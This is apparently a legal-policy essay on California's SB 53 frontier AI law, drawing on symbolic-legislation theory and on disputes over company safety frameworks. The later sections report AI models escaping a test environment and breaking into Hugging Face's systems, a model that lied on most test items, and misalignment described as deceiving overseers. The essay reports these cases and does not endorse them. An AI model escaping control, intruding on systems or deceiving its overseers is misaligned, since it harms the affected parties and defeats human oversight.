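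Hyde (1990), in *A Theory of Labor Legislation*, criticizes Edelman's division between insiders who compete for real benefits and a public that only watches. Insiders need symbols too, because unions and employers cannot bargain without shared ideas of who the parties are and what they may demand. Lobbyists, safety researchers and state officials likewise need a phrase such as "catastrophic risk" before they can negotiate about such risks. Yet Hyde expects much the same kind of statute as Edelman does, arguing that when workers cause trouble, governments often respond with very public reforms that declare rights but provide few remedies.

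### Status and compromise

A law can also matter to its supporters because it shows whose values count. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield made this argument about the American temperance movement in *Symbolic Crusade* (1963). In his account, Prohibition was a victory for rural, native-born, middle-class Protestants over urban Catholic immigrants. Even while people drank illegally, its supporters had won public recognition for their way of life, because their disapproval of drinking was now written into the Constitution.

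People who spent years hearing that their fear of AI was science fiction might value recognition in the same way. Nobody has to deceive them, since they may know how little SB 53 requires. The danger is that they accept the definition of catastrophic risk as a victory and give up an audit requirement or a larger fine to get it. Evidence that the law does not work may then have little effect on them. Schwitters (2016), in *How Law Matters*, notes that people who support harsher sentences to take a position do not change their minds when told that harsher sentences fail.

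The sociologist Vilhelm Aubert studied a 1948 Norwegian law that limited housemaids' working hours and gave them a right to overtime pay. He and his colleagues interviewed maids and housewives in Oslo soon afterward and found widespread ignorance of the law and many violations. Nobody inspected private homes, and a maid who wanted the rules enforced had to complain about the employer she lived with. In parliament, reformers could present the law as an advance for workers, while skeptics were reassured that it mostly required what decent employers already did.

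*From the Editor*, an introduction to an issue of the *Law & Society Review*, describes such gaps between law and practice as an "implicit compromise between advocates and opponents of change". Neither side wants to concede in public, so advocates get the text they want and opponents get weak enforcement. SB 53 looks much like this bargain. A California State Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft described its provision on shutting down a model in an emergency as "a disclosure requirement only". SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, but under the later draft a developer could apparently have complied by disclosing that it had no such ability.

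Legislators can reach a compromise of this kind without intending to deceive anyone. Fernández Blanco (2025), in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*, argues that laws are symbolic to different degrees and that legislators sometimes produce a mainly symbolic one by mistake. The paper also distinguishes efficacy, which is whether people comply with a law or courts apply it, from effectiveness, which is whether the law achieves its goal. SB 53 could have high efficacy but low effectiveness if every developer published every required document on time and the chance of a catastrophe did not change.

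### Overpromising, and two defenses of it

The legal scholar John Dwyer described a different fault in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). Some statutes promise an environment free of risk and order an agency to deliver it, whatever the cost. Legislators take credit for the promise, while the agency, which cannot shut down whole industries, delays and takes the blame. Dwyer's main example was section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covers hazardous air pollutants. In *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, Graham also blames the section's strict terms for its lack of results.

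SB 53 has nearly the opposite problem. Its duties are easy to carry out, and it does not require any agency to make anyone safe. It resembles the laws Dwyer describes only in the gap between the danger it states and the legal means it provides, so Dwyer's account of paralyzed regulators does not apply.

A well-known defense of overpromising does not transfer to AI law either. *Defending Overstatement* (Giovinazzo, 2006) argues that Congress deliberately wrote impossible goals into the Clean Air Act to commit the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in advance and overcome resistance from industry. The act requires the EPA to set air quality standards based on health alone. Many pollutants do some harm at any concentration, so taken literally the act would require a standard of zero, which would end driving. In practice the EPA sets standards above zero and considers costs when deciding how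 to meet them. The extreme language stops the EPA from using cost as an excuse for setting no standard, and in 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban on considering costs when setting standards.

This works because the act puts a duty on an agency and others can sue when the agency neglects it. Giovinazzo criticized the EPA for refusing to regulate carbon dioxide, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in a case that states and environmental groups had brought. SB 53 allows no equivalent suit, so a Californian who thinks catastrophic risk is too high cannot sue the Office of Emergency Services for failing to lower it.

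The Dutch legal theorists Bart van Klink and Willem Witteveen view symbolic law more favorably. As Schwitters explains it, they think that commands backed by sanctions often fail in complex fields where legislators lack expertise, and that a legislature does better to enact general clauses and let citizens, experts and affected groups work out what they mean. In their account, the law supplies a vocabulary and "a source of arguments", and people comply because the discussion has persuaded them. SB 53 partly fits this description, since it names ten topics and leaves the content open.

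Schwitters doubts that persuasion alone can achieve so much. A legislature's arguments count for more than an ordinary citizen's because it has formal authority and can resort to force. Clear rules also help people enforce the law on one another. A diner can tell a smoker to stop because both know the rule. An outsider would find it much harder to tell a developer that its "approach" to a topic is illegal. And although outsiders can read a frontier AI framework under SB 53, the company alone decides what goes into it, so the discussion that van Klink and Witteveen want may never happen.

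### A smog law that voters accepted

Newig (2007) argues in *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception* that voters may be willing to let an ineffective law deceive them. The main example is Germany's Summer Smog Act of 1995. Sunlight turns pollutants, many of them from car exhaust, into ozone, which can damage the lungs. In a 1993 poll, 72 percent of Germans supported a general traffic ban in large cities when ozone passed certain limits. In another poll a year later, 86 percent supported speed limits during smog. The car industry fought even temporary speed limits because it feared they would set a precedent for a permanent limit on the motorways.

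The law that passed allowed driving bans on the worst days but exempted many cars, including those with catalytic converters. Public attention then fell abruptly. Newig rejects the possibility that people would have lost interest anyway, because interest in environmental problems normally fades much more gradually.

Public alarm can also lead to enforceable duties. Newig's example is a German ordinance of 1983 on large combustion plants, which followed public fear that acid rain was killing the forests. The ordinance forced power stations to clean their exhaust gases, and sulfur dioxide emissions fell steeply.

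Comparing the two cases suggests that politicians and voters can both gain from an ineffective law when three conditions hold. Voters must want action, effective action must burden an organized industry or the voters themselves, and the problem must be complicated enough that few people can tell whether the law is working. Politicians then get credit without making powerful enemies, and voters can feel that the problem is under control without having to drive less. No single voter has much reason to look more closely, because one better-informed vote changes almost nothing.

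SB 53 easily meets some of these conditions. AI safety rules are popular, and the companies that would pay for strict ones are rich and organized. Complexity is an even bigger problem than it was with smog, because nobody can measure the chance that a model will help kill more than 50 people the way engineers can measure sulfur dioxide at the chimney. Five years without an AI catastrophe in California wouldn't show that the law had worked, since there may have been no catastrophe to prevent.

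The part of the argument about voters' own sacrifices applies less well to AI. A binding safety standard would fall mainly on a few developers, much as the 1983 ordinance fell on power stations. Ordinary users might wait some months for a better chatbot, which is a smaller sacrifice than not driving to work, so they have less reason to fool themselves.

SB 53 is a less convincing case of deception than the smog law. Newig sets aside laws that openly impose no legal obligations, because they are not presented as solutions. SB 53 does impose obligations, but its title refers to transparency rather than safety, and the governor admitted that it was not enough. Still, few voters read statutes, and someone who hears that California has passed a law on catastrophic AI risk may reasonably assume that it forbids something dangerous.

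### How companies come to define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) explains how a law can lose force after it passes, even if lawmakers meant it seriously. Her book *Working Law* is about American civil rights law and the workplace. Her theory, legal endogeneity, is that the organizations a law regulates help determine what the law comes to mean. The process has six stages, and most have a possible counterpart in AI.

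| Stage | Employment discrimination | Frontier AI under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The law is ambiguous | Congress bans discrimination but says little about what employers must do to prevent it | The statute requires a framework but sets no acceptable level of risk |
| Professionals interpret it | Lawyers and personnel managers tell employers which policies will protect them | Law firms tell developers how to assemble a framework |
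| Similar structures spread | Employers copy one another's anti-harassment policies and complaint procedures | Developers could settle on a standard format for frameworks |
| Business aims reshape the law's aims | Managers treat a complaint of discrimination as a personality clash to smooth over | Managers could treat "Is this model safe?" as "Did we complete the procedure?" |
| The structures enter disputes | Employers cite their procedures, and some employees decide not to sue | Companies could cite their frameworks when officials or victims complain |
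| Courts defer | Judges infer fair treatment from the existence of a procedure | Judges could infer reasonable care from the existence of a framework |

The last stage is the most important, because by then a procedure can protect an employer whether or not it prevents discrimination. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and four colleagues studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, and were most likely to do so when plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on something about the organization that a court could not observe directly.

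The finding about unobservable qualities is bad news for AI safety, because a judge can easily see a company's 40-page framework but not whether the company takes catastrophic risk seriously. The finding about clout is more encouraging, at least for cases under SB 53, because the plaintiff would be the state attorney general. A bereaved family suing for negligence would have less clout.

Judges took decades to start treating employers' procedures as evidence of compliance. SB 53 also reaches part of this final stage, but does so at once, because a court deciding whether a large developer has broken its framework must use the developer's own document as the standard. ZwillGen, a law firm, advises developers to gather their policies into a single framework and comply with it rigorously, since misleading statements can now lead to civil liability. The advice is sensible, but a lawyer who gives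 it has a reason to strike out any promise the company might fail to keep.

Enforceability is still an improvement on what came before. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that it was often unclear whether companies followed their frameworks, and recommends that outsiders check. It distinguishes these compliance checks from reviews of whether a framework is adequate. Lauren Edelman's theory is mainly a warning about adequacy. Better compliance checks might increase deference, since a clean report would make a weak framework look respectable.

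The theory allows for better outcomes. In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on the book, Catherine Albiston asks when symbolic structures might be effective. Another essay, *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), argues that managers' influence over legal ideas is not always harmful. A complaint procedure does some good if the person running it can overrule a manager. By the same reasoning, a framework is more than a symbol if it specifies a test result that must block a release and gives someone the authority to block it.

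### The size of the fine

A large penalty could make up for some of this vagueness, because companies would be afraid of guessing wrong. But SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The threshold for a large developer is $500 million in yearly revenue, so one fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is at most 0.01 percent. Fines for several violations can add up, and ten maximum fines would cost a developer just above the threshold nearly 2 percent of its yearly revenue.

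A company might also expect to avoid a fine. Suppose that reporting an incident would delay a product and cost the company $20 million, and that the attorney general has a one in four chance of discovering the failure to report and winning in court. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is at most $250,000. The maximum would have to be more than $80 million for fines alone to make not reporting unprofitable. Even if it were certain to be fined, the company would save at least $19 million by not reporting.

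Reputational harm, whistleblowers and other lawsuits could still discourage a company from staying silent, but the fine adds so little deterrence that SB 53 depends heavily on them.

### Four routes to crowding out

"Crowding out" covers four different processes. They lead to different predictions, and evidence for one may tell us little about the others.

One way toothless language can crowd out enforceable duties is that people hear the government has acted and stop asking it to. Murray Edelman makes this argument, and the German smog law is the model for it. If he is right, press coverage and pressure on legislators should drop soon after a weak law passes, and sponsors of stronger bills should often hear that the state already has a law. The drop should be largest among people who overestimate the law. If people who know what SB 53 requires lose interest just as fast, the cause is probably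 something else.

The distraction route concerns harms other than catastrophe. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose "Stochastic Parrots" paper had criticized large language models, responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from what people and companies do with it now, such as exploiting workers, and that talk of a future apocalypse drew attention away from these harms. *Nature* made a similar complaint that year in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, even a strong law on catastrophic risk could do damage if it used up time and staff that would have gone to addressing discrimination, fraud or surveillance.

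Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, gives a related reason why present harms lose out. Lawmakers increasingly treat AI as a matter of risk regulation, which assumes that society will use the technology and only needs to adjust it. That approach is poorly suited to harms to dignity, privacy and equality, which are hard to quantify. Kaminski concludes that regulators must "do better than light-touch risk regulation". SB 53, which came later, shows the difficulty. A faulty hiring system that wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants would add nothing to the act's count of deaths and injuries, and probably nothing to its total of property damage.

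If catastrophic-risk talk distracts from present harms, bills and enforcement on those harms should become rarer or weaker as catastrophic risk gains attention. Interest in catastrophic risk should stay high, whereas the satisfied-demand argument predicts that it will fall. Early signs do not favor the distraction argument. According to Wharton, 38 states passed more than 100 AI laws in the 12 months around SB 53's passage, most of them about consumer protection and bias. But that count doesn't measure how strong the laws are or how many would have passed without the talk of catastrophic risk.

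Legal exclusion is simpler, because a weak law can forbid a stronger one even if the public remains worried and well informed. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from passing stronger rules, but the larger fear is that Congress will adopt a similar law and bar the states from going further, which lawyers call pre-emption. Wharton reports that the big AI companies have pushed for a federal law to block state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes SB 53 as "a first step towards more transparency" but objects to making it the national standard.

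SB 53 could also crowd out stricter duties informally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* predicts that companies will follow one set of safety practices across the country, which would make SB 53 a national standard in effect. Other states can still demand more, but companies will already have a system that they want to defend.

If the main danger is that weak laws exclude stronger ones, companies that opposed every AI law should start supporting weak ones that override stronger rules. Stronger rules should then disappear on an identifiable date, when a statute takes effect or a court blocks them, without any change in public demand. Not every legal attack on state rules would be evidence of exclusion. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. If it succeeds, the obstacle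 to stronger rules will be federal opposition to state regulation, which existed before SB 53 and doesn't depend on it.

Finally, a developer can use its compliance paperwork as a defense in court. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. A developer whose model had contributed to a disaster could show the jury its framework, its published reports and its perfect filing record. California has gone a little further with a separate law, SB 813, which creates a voluntary audit system. Moses reports that an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability in a later lawsuit over harm from AI. An audit could help a careful company but expose a careless one, so the rule does not simply favor the industry.

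If toothless language crowds out enforceable duties by this route, court records should show companies citing their frameworks in negligence cases and judges accepting them without examining their quality. The frameworks should also become vaguer over time as lawyers learn which sentences create liability. This could continue for years with few people noticing, because it doesn't require the public to lose interest or a legislature to pass another law.

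### Whether anything stronger could have passed

A weak law can crowd out a strong one only if the strong one could have passed. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year before signing SB 53, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the later law as the result of a "yearlong rethink" after that veto. SB 53's requirements are lighter, and companies can work out the details as they establish best practices. If the alternative in 2025 was no law at all, SB 53 did not crowd out a stronger one, even though it is weaker than SB 1047. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* treats the narrowness as an advantage, since policymakers can use the disclosures to learn which dangers are real before they write stricter rules.

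Whether passing a weak law was a mistake depends heavily on how likely a strong one was without it. In an invented example, a strong law is worth 10, a weak one 2, and no law 0. If the strong law has a 15 percent chance without the weak one, waiting for it is worth 1.5 on average, so passing the weak law is better even if it rules out the strong law forever. If the chance is 30 percent, waiting is worth 3, and passing the weak law is a mistake only if it cuts the chance of a strong law to below 12.5 percent.

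Critics can accept this reasoning but dispute the value of 2 assigned to SB 53. If the law is worth only 0.2, because the documents are vague and nobody checks them, then it does more harm than good even if it only cuts the chance of a strong law from 30 to 28 percent. Supporters think a weak law raises the chance of a strong one rather than lowers it.

The claim that nothing stronger could pass was a good excuse for SB 53 in 2025, but it will be a weaker excuse for leaving the law unchanged after Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027. California's legislature passed SB 1047, with its testing and shutdown requirements, in 2024, so the obstacle that year was Newsom. Moses already wants the legislature to try again with a shutdown law under the next governor, Xavier Becerra.

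## Whether legal wording changes what AI companies do

Supporters of SB 53 expect its language to make developers more careful, while critics expect it to produce little besides documents. An experiment on AI companies could hardly settle this, because there are too few large ones to divide into groups. Researchers have tested whether law can influence voters, laboratory volunteers and the general public when there is little or no enforcement. It often can, though it mostly affects beliefs or small personal decisions.

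### Tests outside AI

*Is There An Expressive Function of Law?* (Funk 2007), one of the few field studies, examines voting in Switzerland. In 1951, five cantons (states) fined people who failed to vote, usually less than a dollar. Four later abolished both the duty to vote and the fine, at different times. Funk found that turnout fell significantly after abolition, although the fines had been only symbolic.

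*Is there an expressive function of Law?* (Funk 2004), an earlier version of the paper, covers national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999 and uses the other cantons to account for the general decline in Swiss turnout. Abolishing mandatory voting reduced turnout by six to ten percentage points on average, depending on the method. The loss of a one-dollar fine is unlikely to explain the drop, because voters did not seem very sensitive to practical incentives. Turnout did not rise significantly when cantons introduced postal voting, which saved people a trip to the polls.

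This evidence comes from only four changes in the law, and their effects differed. Turnout fell by between 5 and nearly 20 percent in three cantons, but Zurich showed no significant effect. Turnout in Zurich had already been falling unusually fast, so the decline may have led the canton to abolish the duty to vote, instead of the other way around. The effect was also largest where most people had been voting anyway. And we may not learn much about the first year of a new duty from the end of one that had lasted for decades.

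The study also doesn't quite separate the effect of a law's wording from the effect of its penalties. Police officers once went from house to house collecting the fines, and cantons later sent a yearly bill or added the fines to people's taxes, so nonvoters were regularly reminded of the duty. Eight other cantons had a duty to vote but fined nobody, and Funk did not focus on them partly because their citizens might have forgotten the duty existed. Events in two cantons in the 1920s suggest that a duty with no fine does little to raise turnout. Turnout responded when Vaud began charging nonvoters two francs, more than a metalworker's average hourly wage, but not when Ticino changed its voting law without adding a punishment.

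McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler tested the focal point theory in a laboratory in 2005. Participants played Hawk/Dove, a game in which, as at McAdams's crossroads, each player wants to insist while the other gives way, but both do badly if both insist. Some players got a message that pointed to one of the two peaceful outcomes. The message carried no reward or penalty, yet it made that outcome more common, even when the players could see that a mechanical device had picked it at random. A message from another participant worked significantly better than the device only if that participant had earned the role on merit.

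This is good evidence for the theory in situations where everyone wants to avoid a collision, but the game does not test the theory in a prisoner's dilemma. The stakes were also tiny compared with those of a model launch.

In a 2017 paper, the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage. In a controlled experiment, participants who learned that such a ruling was likely became more supportive and thought public support was higher. Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real ruling. After it, respondents thought other Americans had become more supportive, but their own attitudes did not change. The survey had no comparison group unaffected by the ruling, and it measured beliefs rather than conduct.

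Roberto Galbiati and three other economists found a similar effect in a 2021 paper, using daily surveys from Britain around the start of the first Covid lockdown in March 2020. When the government introduced the rules, people's beliefs about what others thought of social distancing changed sharply and came closer to what others really thought. The economists concluded that people had mostly learned from the law about a norm that already existed. However, police could fine people for breaking the lockdown, so the study did not test the effect of words alone.

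### What carries over to a few large companies

Some conditions for legal wording to influence behavior are more favorable among AI developers than in these studies. Large companies employ lawyers who read statutes, so they are unlikely to forget a duty as a Swiss voter might. There are also few enough of these companies to watch one another closely, and each can read its rivals' frameworks the day they are published, whereas players in a laboratory game have to guess what a stranger will do.

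The leading AI developers probably learned less from the law than British residents learned from the lockdown about what their neighbors thought, because the developers had already said publicly that they took catastrophic risks seriously. Their employees may have had more to learn. If the same-sex marriage result applies to workplaces, an engineer might come to think that colleagues would support a delay for safety reasons, even if nobody's private opinion had changed. That effect would be useful, but predicting it is a guess based on a very different setting.

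The biggest obstacle to applying the Swiss result to AI companies is how much more they might have to give up than voters do. Voting takes perhaps an hour, so a mild sense of duty can be enough to get someone to vote. Delaying a model might cost a company many millions of dollars, and the people who decide whether to delay it answer to investors.

Companies also respond to law differently from most people, because their lawyers read the text, while most people never do and respond only to its gist. Under SB 53, the most important text is the framework that the company writes itself. The message in the Hawk/Dove game pointed players to a specific outcome. SB 53 similarly points developers to publishing a framework, but not to specific promises within it. If the experiments are any guide, developers are likely to publish frameworks and adopt the statute's terms, but they may not agree on stricter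 promises.

### The documents companies published

Most of the leading developers had safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major US companies promised world leaders that they would maintain such policies and follow them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks those promises. California's legislators found in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset about compliance with rules, reproduces this finding.

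The law did lead companies to write new documents. Just before it took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which had promised particular safeguards, or a pause, if a model reached particular capabilities. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. The law therefore made the vague framework binding, but not the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy.

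In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy too, dropping its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put the company under great pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said competitors were "blazing ahead." Both explanations are about competition, so SB 53 probably did not cause the change. The law did not prevent the change either, because the pause commitment was not in the document Anthropic had written for it.

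OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves both as the company's framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework under the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI kept its older voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to describe its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that the law does not require. Much of the new document's wording can be traced to its source.

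| Part of the Frontier Governance Framework | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | SB 53 |
| Autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | SB 53 |
| Harmful manipulation, such as election interference | EU Code of Practice |
| Upper two tiers of hacking ability | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Upper two tiers of biological and chemical weapons ability | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |

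California's definition did get into the company's rules, then, and on paper it lowered the bar a long way. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (OpenAI did not copy the definition perfectly, since its sentence leaves out serious injuries.)

But OpenAI's capability tiers hardly changed. OpenAI had designed the thresholds around thousands of casualties, and it carried them into the new document almost word for word, although one might expect them to be lower now that 50 deaths count as a catastrophe. The wording of the law changed how OpenAI defines the harm, but for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, it seems to have had little effect on how capable a model must be to count as dangerous.

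The promises attached to the top tier also became weaker. The Preparedness Framework calls a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The third tier of the Frontier Governance Framework describes the same abilities, but the table of tiers lists no safeguards. A later passage commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk the company judges unacceptable, but it doesn't explicitly commit OpenAI to halting development.

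The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that companies' existing frameworks tend to cover only some kinds of risk, and that their scope and thresholds vary substantially. They typically set no numerical limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The report calls their effectiveness uncertain, partly because there is little public information about whether companies follow them. It came out in February 2026, so it describes the starting point for SB 53 better than the law's results. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make.

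### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its framework began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report on a new model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. A High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule the possibility out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, and it succeeded in 80 percent of the simulated network attacks, up from 53 percent for its predecessor.

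For models rated High in cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tighter security and protections against misuse by customers. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI.

 Misalignment here means that a model works against what its developer intended, for instance by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported on February 10 that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these misalignment safeguards, and therefore of breaking SB 53's requirement that a company follow its own framework. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

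OpenAI argued that its framework did not require the safeguards. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require them only if a High rating for hacking occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and it told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It did not argue that it had the safeguards in place. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but it conceded in the system card that this monitoring, which happens after the fact, would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

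The framework gives this reading some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the same row of OpenAI's table, in the column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model skilled at hacking and capable of long-range autonomy might escape the company's controls. One can argue that the misalignment safeguards address that danger and are unnecessary without it.

The column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition, though. A separate table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If OpenAI's reading were right, the line about misalignment in the cybersecurity row would add very little. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on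 the forum LessWrong about the 2025 framework, had given the same reading as the critics, but qualified it with "probably". The critics' reading is better, but OpenAI's is not absurd.

OpenAI's claim that the model lacked autonomy was weaker. By its own account, it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and staff judgment. The same system card reports that US government testers saw the model keep making progress after tens of hours of analysis, and that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." OpenAI also applied two standards of proof: it rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule that rating out, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, the safeguards might have been necessary even on its own reading.

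The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It appears to have taken no public action on the complaint. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over a later incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law in its caption.

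No court has ruled, so OpenAI's reading of its own rule has prevailed in practice. A company that calls a new condition a clarification can also claim that it has no change to publish or justify under SB 53. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could apply the same principle to frameworks, which would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

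### Later disputes over the same promises

The argument about autonomy resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quoted Johnston asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The attack shows that by July OpenAI could no longer use its earlier defense for newer models, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

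Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed that this was the plain reading but thought it could be disputed, because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face might not qualify. Two months earlier, OpenAI had named a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53, which left the promise to halt in a document that Nolan described as voluntary.

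In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new framework as well. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had instead assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance.

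The outcome could again depend on a few words, because OpenAI promises to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. A court might still ask why the tiers were neither appropriate nor practicable for any category in three consecutive releases.

Other companies have also read their commitments narrowly, and SB 53 has not stopped the practice so far. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, up from 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first pointed to its evaluation of the older model, then said it had done additional safety evaluations. Elon Musk's xAI did something similar before SB 53 became law. In August 2025 it set a rule against deploying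 any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test, and a week later it released one that lied 71.9 percent of the time. It said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### Separating the words from other influences

The frameworks exist mostly because of voluntary commitments, since the leading companies had frameworks before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. EU law explains some of what the newer frameworks cover. Nothing in SB 53 would have led OpenAI to include election interference, but EU duties on the most capable models have applied since August 2025. Both laws cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, so a company subject to both might have written much the same categories without SB 53.

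The fine itself is too small to have had much effect, but a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could embarrass it in front of customers and other regulators. Lawyers therefore have a reason to keep promises modest, which fits the thinner documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for the law. Lauren Edelman's account of how companies shape the meaning of compliance would also predict such modest promises.

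Publicity is the influence hardest to separate from legal wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct because the documents describing both were public, and OpenAI had published such documents before any law required it to. When xAI ignored its own threshold in 2025, critics could call it a broken promise. SB 53 let them call it a violation of state law when OpenAI appeared to do the same six months later, and a reporter could ask the attorney general about it.

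AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. The record so far supports the weaker claim that the law makes it more awkward for a company to depart openly from a commitment. The company can still reinterpret the commitment or move it to another document. None of these disputes is known to have delayed a release.

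The July attack seems to have affected OpenAI more directly than the statute's wording did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company is rewriting its safety rules because of its agents' breakout.

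## Whether the reporting channels bring in information

The July 2026 attack was also the first serious test of whether SB 53 gets information to the state. Officials can read a company's promises in its published framework, but they also need to hear when something has gone wrong. Supporters of the law expected incident reports to supply the evidence for better rules. The office that would have received a report on the attack said OpenAI was not required to file one.

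### Who has to tell the state what

Developers have 15 days to send California's Office of Emergency Services an incident report, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. The report is brief, covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Business groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. The law partly addresses this by allowing, but not requiring, developers to amend their reports later.

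Members of the public can use the same online portal, on the page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They too have to explain why an event qualifies, which may be difficult for outsiders. For example, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. During those days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose model it ran on. The office may also ignore reports from the public.

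The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use could be more valuable than the incident reports, because companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. But SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" without setting a minimum number or standard of assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such rules give companies a reason to assess less, or less rigorously. The law reduces this incentive a little, because a large developer must describe its approach to internal risks in its framework and then follow it.

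The summaries may also not be shared widely. SB 53 expressly lets the office and the attorney general send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government. That provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, and the law requires the office to restrict access to them to staff who need to know. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions like this confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

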